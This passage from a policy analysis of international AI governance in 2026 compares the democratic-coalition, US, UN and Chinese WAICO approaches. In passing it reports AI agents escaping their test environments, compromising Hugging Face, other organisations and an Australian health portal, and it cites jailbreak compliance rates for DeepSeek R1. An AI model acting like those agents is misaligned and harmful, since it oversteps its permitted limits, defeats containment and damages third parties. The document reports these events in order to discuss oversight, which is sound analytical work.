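Democracies have already started to cooperate on a smaller scale. Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that study and test advanced models. In May 2024, some of them agreed to link these institutes in an international network. Belfield lists the founders as Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, Japan, Canada, Australia, France, Germany, Italy and the EU's AI Office. Kenya had joined by the network's first meeting, in San Francisco that November. In December 2025, the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

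The new name leaves out "safety" but describes the work quite well. Members try to develop common ways of testing models, and several institutes have tested the same model and compared their results. This is useful because a common rule is of little use if two countries can test the same model and reach opposite conclusions. But the network doesn't license models or order developers to change them. Its work shows that friendly governments can quickly start working together on measurement, which is much easier than agreeing on strict rules.

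China is not a member. Belfield notes that China had committed by 2024 to creating a safety institute, so the lack of a Chinese counterpart was unlikely to be a lasting obstacle. Members can still examine Chinese open-weight models without Beijing's help, as the American institute did with a version of DeepSeek's R1. Anthropic reports that, under a common jailbreaking technique, the model complied with 94 per cent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for American models. Outsiders cannot test private Chinese models in this way, and Anthropic says that Chinese developers increasingly keep their best models private.

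### Borders, races and double standards

Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that the dangers Amodei describes would cross the coalition's borders. A pathogen designed with AI would infect people in both member and non-member states. Ryan argues that rules work only if inspectors can see the places where the risks arise, and that people are more likely to accept rules they helped write. Poorer countries with weak hospitals and cyber defences are among the most exposed, yet Amodei's June essay mentions them only as recipients of AI's benefits. Ryan points to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA, which included rivals as well as friends.

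A supporter can answer that rules among democracies would protect outsiders too. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were American, and a coalition with strict rules might have stopped them before they reached anyone. This is a good answer for dangers that begin inside the coalition but a poor one for those that begin in China, which the American institute's figures on DeepSeek suggest could be considerable. Amodei's third step is meant to deal with the dangers from China, so the case for democracies agreeing first depends on how soon they turn to other countries.

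Critics also worry that shutting China out will make it race harder. Belfield accepts that China could feel threatened if a bloc of its rivals developed powerful AI and withheld the chips it needed to follow. He thinks a state in that position could give in, negotiate or try to coerce the leader, for instance with sanctions or cyberattacks. Anthropic argues that a long lead reduces the leader's pressure to cut corners, but the country behind may feel more pressure to do so. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* describes China's ambition to build an alternative structure for governing AI. China might have wanted one even if it had been included, so this is only weak evidence that exclusion drives the split.

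The reply is that China is already racing, and that selling it more chips would mainly help it go faster. This seems right, but a promise to relax the export controls is the most valuable thing democracies could offer in return for Chinese restraint, and in November Amodei wanted to negotiate without relaxing them. If democracies won't relax the controls, their lead still gives them time to be careful, but they have less to bargain with.

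It is also unclear which countries count as democracies. Some critics doubt that the United States can be the home of "democratic AI" while its own democracy is in danger, as Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI is wrapping itself in the American flag to sell democratic AI* reports. Some European leaders are reconsidering their reliance on American technology, and the Trump administration gave them another reason in June when it temporarily barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most powerful models, according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). An ally that had joined a coalition to get access could have suddenly lost it. US-led coalitions are also not always limited to democracies. Pax Silica, which covers chip supply chains, includes Qatar, a monarchy.

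Amodei could reply that his coalition would judge members by their conduct. They would need safeguards against AI-powered repression similar to those he recommends for the United States, such as a ban on using fully autonomous weapons at home and an end to the bulk analysis of personal data bought from private companies. But he recommends these safeguards because American law does not yet provide them. If the coalition applied this test strictly, the United States, its leading member, would have to change its laws to qualify.

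The companies that make this case also compete with Chinese developers. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and a crackdown on Chinese companies that train on American models' outputs, and both would hurt its rivals while doing little harm to Anthropic. This conflict of interest is a reason to check its claims about Chinese developers against other sources, though it doesn't make them wrong. Its support for compulsory testing deserves more trust, because a government with the power to block dangerous models could block Anthropic's.

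## The US government's opposition to global rules

Under President Trump, the US government has preferred voluntary promises from companies to compulsory testing, and it rejects global rules altogether. Trump repeated this rejection to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, saying, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI," according to News' *US opposes ‘globalist regulation’ of AI, Trump tells APEC summit in China* (2026). In the same speech he called the technology "almost completely good", but said it had "some bad elements" and needed careful management.

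Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had explained the position more fully at the UN Security Council on 23 September. News' *US ‘totally rejects’ any attempt to control ‘superintelligence’* (2026) quotes him as saying that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance". He said Americans' elected representatives would legislate for Americans, and other governments should do the same for their own people. According to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump’s ‘Superintelligence’ Push to UN Security Council*, he also said the US government had already worked with developers on testing new models, set up clearing houses to coordinate repairs to security flaws, and clarified which existing laws apply to harmful uses.

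Kratsios objects to a body with authority over states, which leaves room for national laws and agreements between governments. Trump's wording, "anything to control" AI, is broader and could include a treaty with China or an act of Congress.

### The case against a global regulator

A global rule might slow down only the companies that are already the easiest to supervise. An American company that secretly skipped a required test would have to worry about its own staff, journalists and the courts. A Chinese company would have much less to fear if its government wanted it to go ahead, and opponents of a deal doubt that anyone could verify what it was doing.

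Suppose that American developers are six months ahead and a global body requires three months of testing before each release. If Chinese developers cheat, the American lead in released models falls to three months. The loss need not grow, because a company can train its next model while testers examine the last one. But if the rule also delays training, the Americans lose three months with each generation and have no lead after two generations.

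Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and that the United States was ahead of China "by a lot", MeriTalk reports. The evidence for such a large lead is mixed. In April, Kratsios accused foreign entities based mainly in China of industrial-scale "distillation", which means extracting the abilities of American models to build their own. Michigan Public (2026) covers the accusation, which Beijing rejects, and cites a report that the gap between the two countries' best models had "effectively closed". With a small lead, the United States has less to protect, but even a short delay could put it behind.

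A global body would also give rivals a say over American companies. It would have to include China, whose officials could then help decide when OpenAI may release a product. Inspectors might learn how the product works, and other members could use the body to bargain over trade. Pakistan warned the Security Council that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". In *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, Roytburg (2026) interprets this as a criticism of American controls on chip exports or of rules that would favour a few top models over open ones. An American official could reasonably expect a global safety body to spend much of its time on the export controls, as the Chinese delegation did in Geneva.

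These arguments are strongest against a regulator that can overrule its members, and much weaker against a body that only collects incident reports or a treaty that takes effect once every leading state has joined. Kratsios's alternative also does little about harm that starts abroad. Australia can legislate for its own people, but it has little influence over how OpenAI seals a test environment in the United States, even when an agent escapes and breaks into an Australian health portal. Unlike the EU, most countries don't have a market large enough to make foreign companies follow their rules as a condition of selling there.

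### The White House accord

The administration relies mostly on voluntary measures for US developers. In early August it invited companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic to review a draft process for vetting frontier models before release. Fortune (2026) reported that companies could choose whether to take part and that the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Foreign governments therefore could not judge whether a model that passed was safe enough for their citizens.

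The White House did publish its next agreement. On 29 September Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. These cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and should stop models from hacking into other systems.
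2. An internal team to check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator to assess the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board to receive reports from all of these people and make sure the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The controls apply during training, so they would cover an unreleased prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face. Enforcement is the weak point. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) notes that the accord contains no penalties and leaves open who will choose the auditors and what standards they will use. A company could hire a lenient auditor and still keep its promise. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it creates no new legal requirements.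 Its text does say that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations".

Two weeks later, around 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, wrote that voluntary commitments were not enough. They wanted an international body to set standards for containing AI systems capable of cyberattacks and keep a register of serious incidents. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. According to CNA, he thinks the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. If he is right, companies could fix much of the problem themselves. But by the time of the accord, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all disclosed cases of models reaching beyond their test environments, so good engineering was evidently not yet standard practice even among the companies that signed it.

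### Pax Silica and the Opportunity Statement

The administration offers other countries technology and investment instead of global rules. Kratsios told an audience in Delhi in February that "real AI sovereignty" meant owning and using the best technology for the benefit of one's people. He said a country should not wait until it had tried and failed to build everything itself. He also said Trump had repealed a Biden-era export rule that put India in a "second tier", according to Telegraph India's *We reject global AI governance*.

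Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in 2025, is the main coalition for this purpose. Its founding text, available as the Government of Lithuania's *Pax Silica Declaration*, covers the supply chain from minerals and energy to chips and frontier models. Signatories say they will try to reduce excessive dependencies, work together to protect sensitive technologies and give trusted partners access to the full range of AI technology. The declaration describes trustworthy systems as essential but does not require anyone to test a model, limit its abilities or report an accident.

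Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* puts the Pax Silica coalition at 24 countries plus the EU and Taiwan after a June summit in Washington. Bean defends the coalition but reports complaints that it is non-binding, unfocused and centred on the United States, and that it leaves out Canada and Mexico. Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who convenes it, told the summit that it was "not another international bureaucracy". According to NewsX's *US announces PaxPass to streamline the movement of critical AI goods*, he promised $50 million for PaxPass, a platform to speed up trusted shipments of AI goods.

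On the sidelines of the summit, 35 economies signed the AI Opportunity Statement, reproduced in *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership* from Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. They said they supported policies that encourage innovation and investment, planned joint work on energy, minerals and chips, and wanted private companies to build data centres and develop both open and closed models. The statement is not binding, but it shows that Washington has views on how other countries should regulate AI. Helberg told the summit that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction".

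The San Francisco Declaration, which ten Pax Silica members signed in November, comes a little closer to addressing safety. One of its five proposed working groups would deal with "SI security and resilience", according to Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026). That group could in principle share warnings about runaway agents, but the declaration is mainly about protecting technology and infrastructure from hostile outsiders.

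### The letter telling partners to choose

In August, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the Opportunity Statement. The draft said that signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment that "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It did not name China, but a US official told Reuters that the purpose was to make clear that "you can't have it both ways". According to the Jerusalem Post (2026), which carried the story, countries that also join China's coalition would be excluded from the American one.

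There is no public evidence that Washington sent the letter. The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when officials planned to send it or whether they might change it first. In September, The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan Prepares for China Investment Forum While Pursuing U.S. AI Ties* (2026) found no public sign that Kazakhstan, which belongs to both groups, had received such a demand.

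The policy lasted longer than the draft, however. In October the State Department said publicly that countries could not be trusted partners in Pax Silica while "substantively engaging" in initiatives with a competing vision, according to Business Standard's *As US and China form AI blocs, countries increasingly torn between them*. This is looser than the August wording, under which membership alone was a problem. A country might now be able to remain a member of China's organisation if it did little there. Either version would add a condition that existing members never agreed to, since the Pax Silica Declaration has no clause on exclusive membership.

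### Access to American models

Washington can also pressure other countries by controlling who uses American models. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* (2026) reports that the EU stressed the importance of digital sovereignty after foreigners' access to Anthropic's most capable models was temporarily suspended in June 2026. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that his country wanted "strategic autonomy" through work with trusted partners. He also argued that the United States needed its technology to be used around the world to keep its global position.

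The administration separately blocked American developers from giving Britain's AI Security Institute early access to models for safety testing. It lifted the block on 11 October, CNA reports. While the block lasted, the institute could not give American developers a second opinion before they released a model, even though Britain is a close ally.

The two restrictions changed what foreigners could do more than anything in Pax Silica's texts did, and the US government needed nobody's consent to impose them. But such restrictions cannot stop a foreign government from using open-weight models it has already downloaded.

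### Dependence, rival blocs and the talks with Beijing

Some allies therefore worry about relying on the United States. In GZERO Media's *US plan to divide the world’s AI alliances?* (2026), the political risk analyst Ian Bremmer calls Pax Silica "good" and "overdue" but doubts that governments should bet on Trump's policies when these "might not have staying power". Kratsios answers that no country can build everything itself, so countries should adopt the best technology and keep control of how it is used. This is a fair point about chips and data centres that a country owns, but it doesn't help much with a model that the country only rents, as the June suspension showed.

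The demand to choose could also push undecided countries towards China. Bobur Khodjaev, an aide to Uzbekistan's president, said in August that American companies had the most advanced chips and models while Chinese open models were much cheaper, and that "we would like to have access to both". Eurasianet's *US effort to pressure Central Asian states on AI development falling flat* (2026) concludes that neither Uzbekistan nor Kazakhstan is inclined to comply. This shows reluctance to choose rather than alignment with China. Still, a government that needs cheap AI may find it easier to give up a place in Pax Silica than Chinese models.

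American officials defend Pax Silica in two ways that do not fit together well. The State Department has said that it is "not about isolating others", in a release quoted in IBTimes UK's *US‑Led Pax Silica Push Might Isolate China*. But Gizmodo reports that Helberg has said the partners could "basically block" the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Officials also argue that a country cannot be a trusted partner in one technology system while it helps to build a rival one. This makes some sense for sensitive chips, because a country that works closely with both sides could leak secrets, but less for safety, where a country with contacts in both groups could pass on warnings.

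Critics can also cite the government's dialogue and incident channel with Beijing as an admission that national rules are not enough. Roytburg sees a mismatch between the administration's public stance and its private diplomacy. Kratsios could reply that he accepts dialogue and opposes only global governance, and that a channel for warnings gives nobody authority over American companies. That defence is sound for the channel, but it would be harder to use for the "joint guardrails" that Trump promised the day after his Shenzhen speech, if they turn out to limit what developers may do.

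The November midterms could change domestic policy first. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January 2027, according to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI*. They could hold hearings on the unpublished vetting framework and try to turn the accord's promises into law. Trump could veto the bill, and an override would take a two-thirds vote in each house. Congress also cannot make him negotiate a treaty. But Kratsios told the Security Council that Americans' elected representatives should regulate AI, so the administration would find it awkward to oppose a law on principle. If one passed, it could bind the five American frontier developers that signed the accord, without any international agreement.

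## The view that every state should have a say through the United Nations

An American law, however strict, would give people in Kenya or Singapore no say over models that criminals could use against their hospitals and banks. Supporters of the UN route think this is the main problem with leaving AI to national governments. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, gave a similar reason for backing a joint statement on frontier AI in September. He said the risks cross borders, so effective safeguards need international cooperation, according to The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*.

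The summer's accidents support his view. The German Marshall Fund's *A Small Opening for Global AI Safety* (2026) notes that Anthropic's models compromised three other organisations in July, the same month as the attack on Hugging Face. Google's Gemini and Moonshot's Kimi K3 later acted outside the limits of their safety tests. Singapore could therefore suffer from an American or Chinese experiment, and it regulates neither country's laboratories.

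There are practical reasons to include the countries at risk, as well as fairness. OpenAI took eight days to notice July's intrusion, and during such a gap the victim may be the only one who knows something is wrong. Many of these countries also run the models themselves. *AI global governance needs China to sign on*, an Indian Express column by an Indian adviser on defence and technology, points out that Chinese open-weight models already power applications across Asia, Africa and Latin America. Local governments can regulate those applications, which rules for Western developers don't cover.

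Supporters also expect states to comply more readily with rules they helped write. This is plausible, because a government that won concessions during drafting has less reason to stall afterwards. But it is hard to prove, since the states that help draft rules are often the ones that already wanted them.

### The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the September statement at UN headquarters in New York on the 21st. Its text, on the website of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), is only about 240 words long. The signatories want AI to remain under human direction, oversight and control, and they call for three things:

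1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and independent evaluation by qualified people with enough access to assess the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards and share reports of serious safety incidents. They should also make sure that countries in every region have access to scientific capacity and trusted evaluation.
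3. UN member states should build on existing mechanisms and "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross capability thresholds.

Twenty-two leaders and ministers signed at the launch, on behalf of 20 states and the European Commission. Some news reports gave the total as 22 states, but Finland's president and prime minister both signed, and the Commission is not a state. The states include Germany, Spain, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Other leaders can still sign, but the Indian Express column still gave the total as 20 countries and the EU after Trump signed his accord with AI companies on 29 September.

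Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) stresses that the Call is not binding, creates no agency and sets no thresholds. The signatories address their first demand, compulsory testing, to companies, but only a government can impose a test on an unwilling company. A test before deployment might also have come too late for an internal prototype like the one that attacked Hugging Face.

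Støre compares the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). The comparison suggests more power than the Call's text does. IAEA inspectors can enter nuclear sites because states have signed agreements to let them in, whereas the Call's signatories have agreed only to explore creating an institution. The power to "convene" is also limited. If Moonshot's tests showed that a new model could break into well-defended networks unaided, the institution could call a meeting, but China could attend and still allow the release. The other states would at least have had time to repair their systems.

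The two founders are not firmly committed to the UN either. Stubb told Politico that he personally preferred a body like the IAEA within the UN, but wanted to keep the options open so that nobody would reject the idea merely because of the UN connection. Støre said he would be glad if the G7 and the G20, a group of large economies, took up the subject, because they are more focused. DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”* reports both remarks.

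### The governments that did not sign

The United States, China, Britain, France and India are not on the list. The 20 states that back the Call therefore host almost none of the world's frontier AI development.

The American reason is clear enough from Kratsios's speech to the Security Council two days later, where he rejected any drift towards global governance. China's absence is harder to explain, because Beijing says it favours governance centred on the UN. It has given no public reason. Perhaps it dislikes the prospect of outside verification, but this is a guess.

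Britain's prime minister prefers to develop safety standards through the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, according to ChannelNews' *Plus de 20 pays signent une déclaration appelant à une régulation mondiale* (2026). The same report suggests that France may have wanted to launch its own text. President Macron did launch one in November. France did not object to the UN itself, since it had called the Security Council meeting on AI, where its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to set the rules together within the UN.

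India has not given its reasons. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) infers that New Delhi wanted to keep its options open, and notes India's long-standing argument that governance must not make the gap in capability between countries permanent. The Call promises not to widen the gap in access to AI's benefits, which is weaker than promising to close it. The Tribune still thinks India should act soon, because if Washington and Beijing define an "incident" and a "capability threshold" between themselves, they may later present the definitions to everyone else as settled.

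### The UN's panel and dialogue

The UN already has two AI bodies, which member states agreed to create in the 2024 Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly set them up in August 2025 through *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), a resolution it adopted without a vote.

The General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI from more than 2,600 candidates. They serve in a personal capacity until February 2029 and must produce a report every year, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* (2026). Some come from rival countries. IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) lists two nominees from the United States and others from Russia, Iran and Israel.

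The panel's job is to assess evidence. It presented its first annual report in July 2026 and released a brief on AI safety and loss of human control on the day of the Call. The Tribune reports that the panel also said the Hugging Face incident had exposed an "unravelling" of existing safeguards. But the panel depends on voluntary help from people who know more than it does. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, could not order experts from frontier laboratories and safety institutes to hand over their test results. He encouraged them to engage with the panel, according to WAM's *Guterres welcomes global call to control frontier AI models* (2026).

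The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, has a much wider membership and lets all governments meet companies, researchers and campaigners. Its first session took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026) counts delegations from 163 countries, or about 84 per cent of the UN's members, and more than 3,000 participants. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), by the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives totals of over 170 countries and 4,200 people.

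The session ended with a non-binding summary by its two chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia. CADE lists its recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, the protection of children, and cooperation. These are serious subjects, but they don't include the control of frontier models. Most of the states in the room have no frontier developer and too few computers, so it isn't surprising that they talked more about the shortage. On 8 July, the day after the session closed, OpenAI's agents began to exploit the flaw that let them reach the internet.

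A July 2025 draft of the founding resolution, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), limited both bodies to non-military AI. That limit excludes the subject of the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

Neither body could set the containment standards or keep the incident register that the roughly 400 scientists asked for in October. Their proposal is narrower than the Call's, and it could have put more emphasis on the advantage that victims, as well as developers, can report incidents to the register. Australia could report the breach of its health data portal whether or not the United States took part, and each new member would make the register more complete. An inspection system, by contrast, can't inspect a laboratory in a country that refuses to join.

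### What middle powers can do without the two leaders

Middle powers are states that have some influence over AI policy or supply chains but lack the frontier capability of the United States or China. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) argues that none of them can match those two countries alone, but that together they can keep a real choice over the technology they use.

One option is to deal directly with the companies. On 9 November, Macron gathered governments and developers for the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* names six states that signed (Canada, Bahrain, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands) and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Mistral and Cohere. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* also lists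 Japan. The American Treasury Secretary attended, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) gives the fullest account of the promises. Developers would tell the public about their models' known risks, let qualified outsiders evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. The signatories would publish non-sensitive test results in a standard format in one public repository. Governments would open confidential channels for whistleblowers and clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, including damage across borders.

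Two of the leading American developers accepted promises that their government did not. The gain in coverage is small because the promises are not binding. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) finds neither a timetable nor sanctions in the French communiqué. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against the text but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. The clause on damage may be the most useful part, since each government can write liability into its own law and apply it to any company that does business there.

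Middle powers also have some leverage as customers. After Trump ordered Anthropic in June to block foreigners from its two most advanced models, Macron argued that nobody would buy American AI if Washington could shut it off at any moment. G7 leaders then discussed a "trusted partners" scheme to restore access, according to Japan Today's *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access*. But Anthropic had already taken the models offline on 12 June, as Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026) recounts, and its European customers had no way to stop it. A threat to buy elsewhere also requires an alternative supplier, and the money France promised its own AI industry in case cooperation broke down will take time to produce one.

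Chip inputs look like the strongest source of leverage, because the Netherlands, where ASML is based, signed both Calls, but this leverage would be hard to use. ASML already cannot sell its most advanced machines to China, so a Dutch threat to withhold them would have little effect there. The Dutch could threaten the United States, but it is the ally that protects them. Taiwan, where TSMC is based, is not a UN member, so a body open to every UN member would leave out one of the places that matter most.

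These countries can be more useful by testing models. In November, Britain and Norway said they would explore closer work between Britain's AI Security Institute and its Norwegian counterpart, sharing testing methods and knowledge of what advanced systems can do (Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*). A government with its own testers doesn't have to rely on a developer's claims about a model's safety, provided it has access to the model. Access before release requires the cooperation of the developer and, in practice, of the US government, which blocked the British institute's early access until October.

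### The precedent of the UN's cyber talks

The Indian Express column describes an earlier UN attempt to agree on rules for a digital danger while the great powers were at odds. A UN group of governmental experts on cyberspace first met in 2004, and the talks took about a decade to establish that international law applies there at all. In 2015 the experts agreed on 11 voluntary norms, which the General Assembly endorsed. Under these norms, for example, states should not attack critical infrastructure or knowingly let others use their territory for wrongful acts, and they should help one another on request.

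The next group of experts deadlocked in 2017 over self-defence and the laws of war. In 2018 the Assembly created two rival bodies: a Russian-sponsored working group open to all members and a new US-backed expert group. Both reaffirmed the 11 norms in 2021. A single permanent mechanism, still non-binding, has since replaced the open working group.

This is a discouraging precedent for speed, because states spent 11 years on nonbinding norms, and some states ignored them. In December 2015, hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 people in Ukraine, and the United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack. Russia had helped write the norm against attacking critical infrastructure only months earlier, so the case is also evidence against the theory that states keep the rules they draft.

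The group that broke down in 2017 was the small one, and the working group open to every state reached consensus, so the talks do not show that wide membership causes deadlock. The working group did have an easier task, because it was reaffirming norms that experts had already written. According to the column, states can agree on norms by consensus only when the main adversaries take part. They took part in 2017 and still failed to agree, so their participation may be necessary but isn't sufficient.

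The split between the two cyber bodies also gives some reason for hope about AI, where the United States and China are now building separate coalitions. Both bodies ended up endorsing the same norms, and states later returned to a single forum.

### Delay and enforcement

The UN could create an AI institution fairly easily, because the General Assembly can set up a new body by passing a resolution, as it did with the panel. Giving the institution power over frontier developers would be much harder, because the Assembly's resolutions do not generally bind states. The Security Council can bind them, but the United States and China each have a veto there. A treaty would bind only the states that joined it. The UN therefore cannot force either leading power to accept inspections by any of these routes, so the case for the UN depends on persuading them to accept.

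Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, says a global accord would take years to negotiate while AI companies carried on. He wants the EU and the American government to enforce the laws they already have, including those against hacking, and to threaten executives with prison and companies with fines in the billions (cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI*). Enforcing existing laws would be quicker than negotiating an accord, at least in Europe, but it wouldn't do much about a Chinese laboratory, and it depends on the American government being willing. States could also enforce their own laws while they negotiate.

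Earlier appeals give some support to his pessimism. In September 2025, more than 200 prominent figures, including ten Nobel laureates, asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026, according to MLex's *Global 'red lines' on AI essential, say industry leaders, politicians, laureates* (2025). Less than a month before that deadline, the closest the two leading powers have come to a red line is the unwritten understanding from Shenzhen.

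States might agree faster on a shorter list of rules. Amodei, who otherwise wants democracies to lead, told the Security Council in September that states should begin with targeted agreements that every member could support, such as a ban on using AI to design biological weapons. He also proposed common tests for loss of control and a system for reporting incidents with serious effects on global security, ChannelNews reports. The ban looks the easiest to agree on, since few governments would publicly defend using AI this way, but checking compliance would be as hard as checking anything else about a private model.

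The Indian Express column proposes that national laws bind the laboratories, a scientific body establish the facts, and international inspectors examine only the most capable systems. Middle powers would build the framework now, in a form that the United States and China could join later. This seems a more realistic use of the UN than a global regulator, because the panel already exists and an incident register could start with whichever states were willing. The inspections would still have to wait until the United States and China joined.

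The G20, which Støre and the British government both favour as a forum, would bring in all five missing governments. But it would exclude most of the states the UN route is meant to serve, including Singapore and Norway.

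## China's offer of membership open to any sovereign state

Any state can join the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), whereas the G20 has a fixed list of members, according to *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* by SESEC, a European project that follows standards policy in China. A government does not have to hold elections, share an ideology or host an AI company to join. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, and Chinese officials present its open membership as equality between sovereign states.

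Supporters of open membership can argue that a test of political values would do little for safety. The agents that broke into Hugging Face came from a democracy, and a hijacked network does the same damage whoever governs the country where the attack began. If China failed such a test, the rules would also not cover any Chinese developer. Any existing member can block China from joining the Council of Europe's convention, whereas WAICO is, on paper, open to the United States.

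The offer also links safety to development. A country with few engineers and little computing power can't test a model or trace an attack, so it can do little to enforce a safety rule it has signed. WAICO's first priority is to build its members' AI skills through training, joint research and technical cooperation. Poorer states would benefit at once, which would give them a reason to stay and follow any later rules. This would help safety only if members that ignored the rules risked losing those benefits. Xi called the founding of WAICO an answer to the call of the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). At the same event, Guterres said of AI that "every nation needs a seat at the table".

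### From a declaration to an organisation

Xi proposed the Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023. It was a declaration, with no members or staff. SESEC highlights two of its principles: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN, to narrow the gap between countries.

Premier Li Qiang proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025 at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, along with a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) lists the plan's six principles as benefit to people, respect for sovereignty, development, safety and controllability, fairness and inclusiveness, and open cooperation. Ma Zhaoxu of the Chinese Foreign Ministry said WAICO would begin by drafting technical and ethical guidelines, according to Outlook Business' *What's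 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China*.

Vladimir Putin backed China's proposal in February 2026 (Interfax, 2026), but no country formally announced that it would join until the signing in July, according to *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai* (Stan, 2026). On 16 July, 29 states signed the founding agreement. Official representatives of 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that followed, according to *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (Shanghai Municipal Government, 2026), so many of the governments represented there had not signed.

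More signed soon afterwards. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) describes a ceremony on 31 July at which Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam added their names. SESEC lists 37 signatories and counts Russia as part of Asia:

| Region | Signed on 16 July 2026 | Signed later |
|---|---|---|
| Asia | Cambodia, China, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, Oman, Pakistan, Russia, Tajikistan, Uzbekistan | Brunei, Iran, Vietnam |
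| Africa | Algeria, Senegal, Ethiopia, Cameroon, Kenya, Republic of the Congo, Zambia, Mozambique, Lesotho, South Africa | Sudan, Togo, Tanzania |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Brazil, Cuba, Nicaragua, Venezuela | Dominica |
| Europe | Belarus, Serbia | Georgia |

By November the total had reached 38. A Chinese research centre cited by SESEC estimates that the 37 on the list cover nearly half of the world's territory and population, though the population figure seems slightly high.

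The Business Times' *Waico* points out that no G7 or EU state was among the original 29, and none appears among the later names. India, South Korea, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates are also missing from the list. So is Taiwan, which presumably could not join because China does not recognize it as a state.

China is the only signatory with developers near the frontier. If the other 37 left, WAICO could still cover almost as much frontier development, but it would lose many of the countries where people use Chinese models and could be hurt by them.

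WAICO members can also support stricter rules, as Kenya, Kazakhstan and South Africa did when they signed the Finnish and Norwegian call for compulsory testing of frontier models. Several members may have to decide how active to be in WAICO if the United States insists that its technology partners choose sides.

### What the agreement sets up

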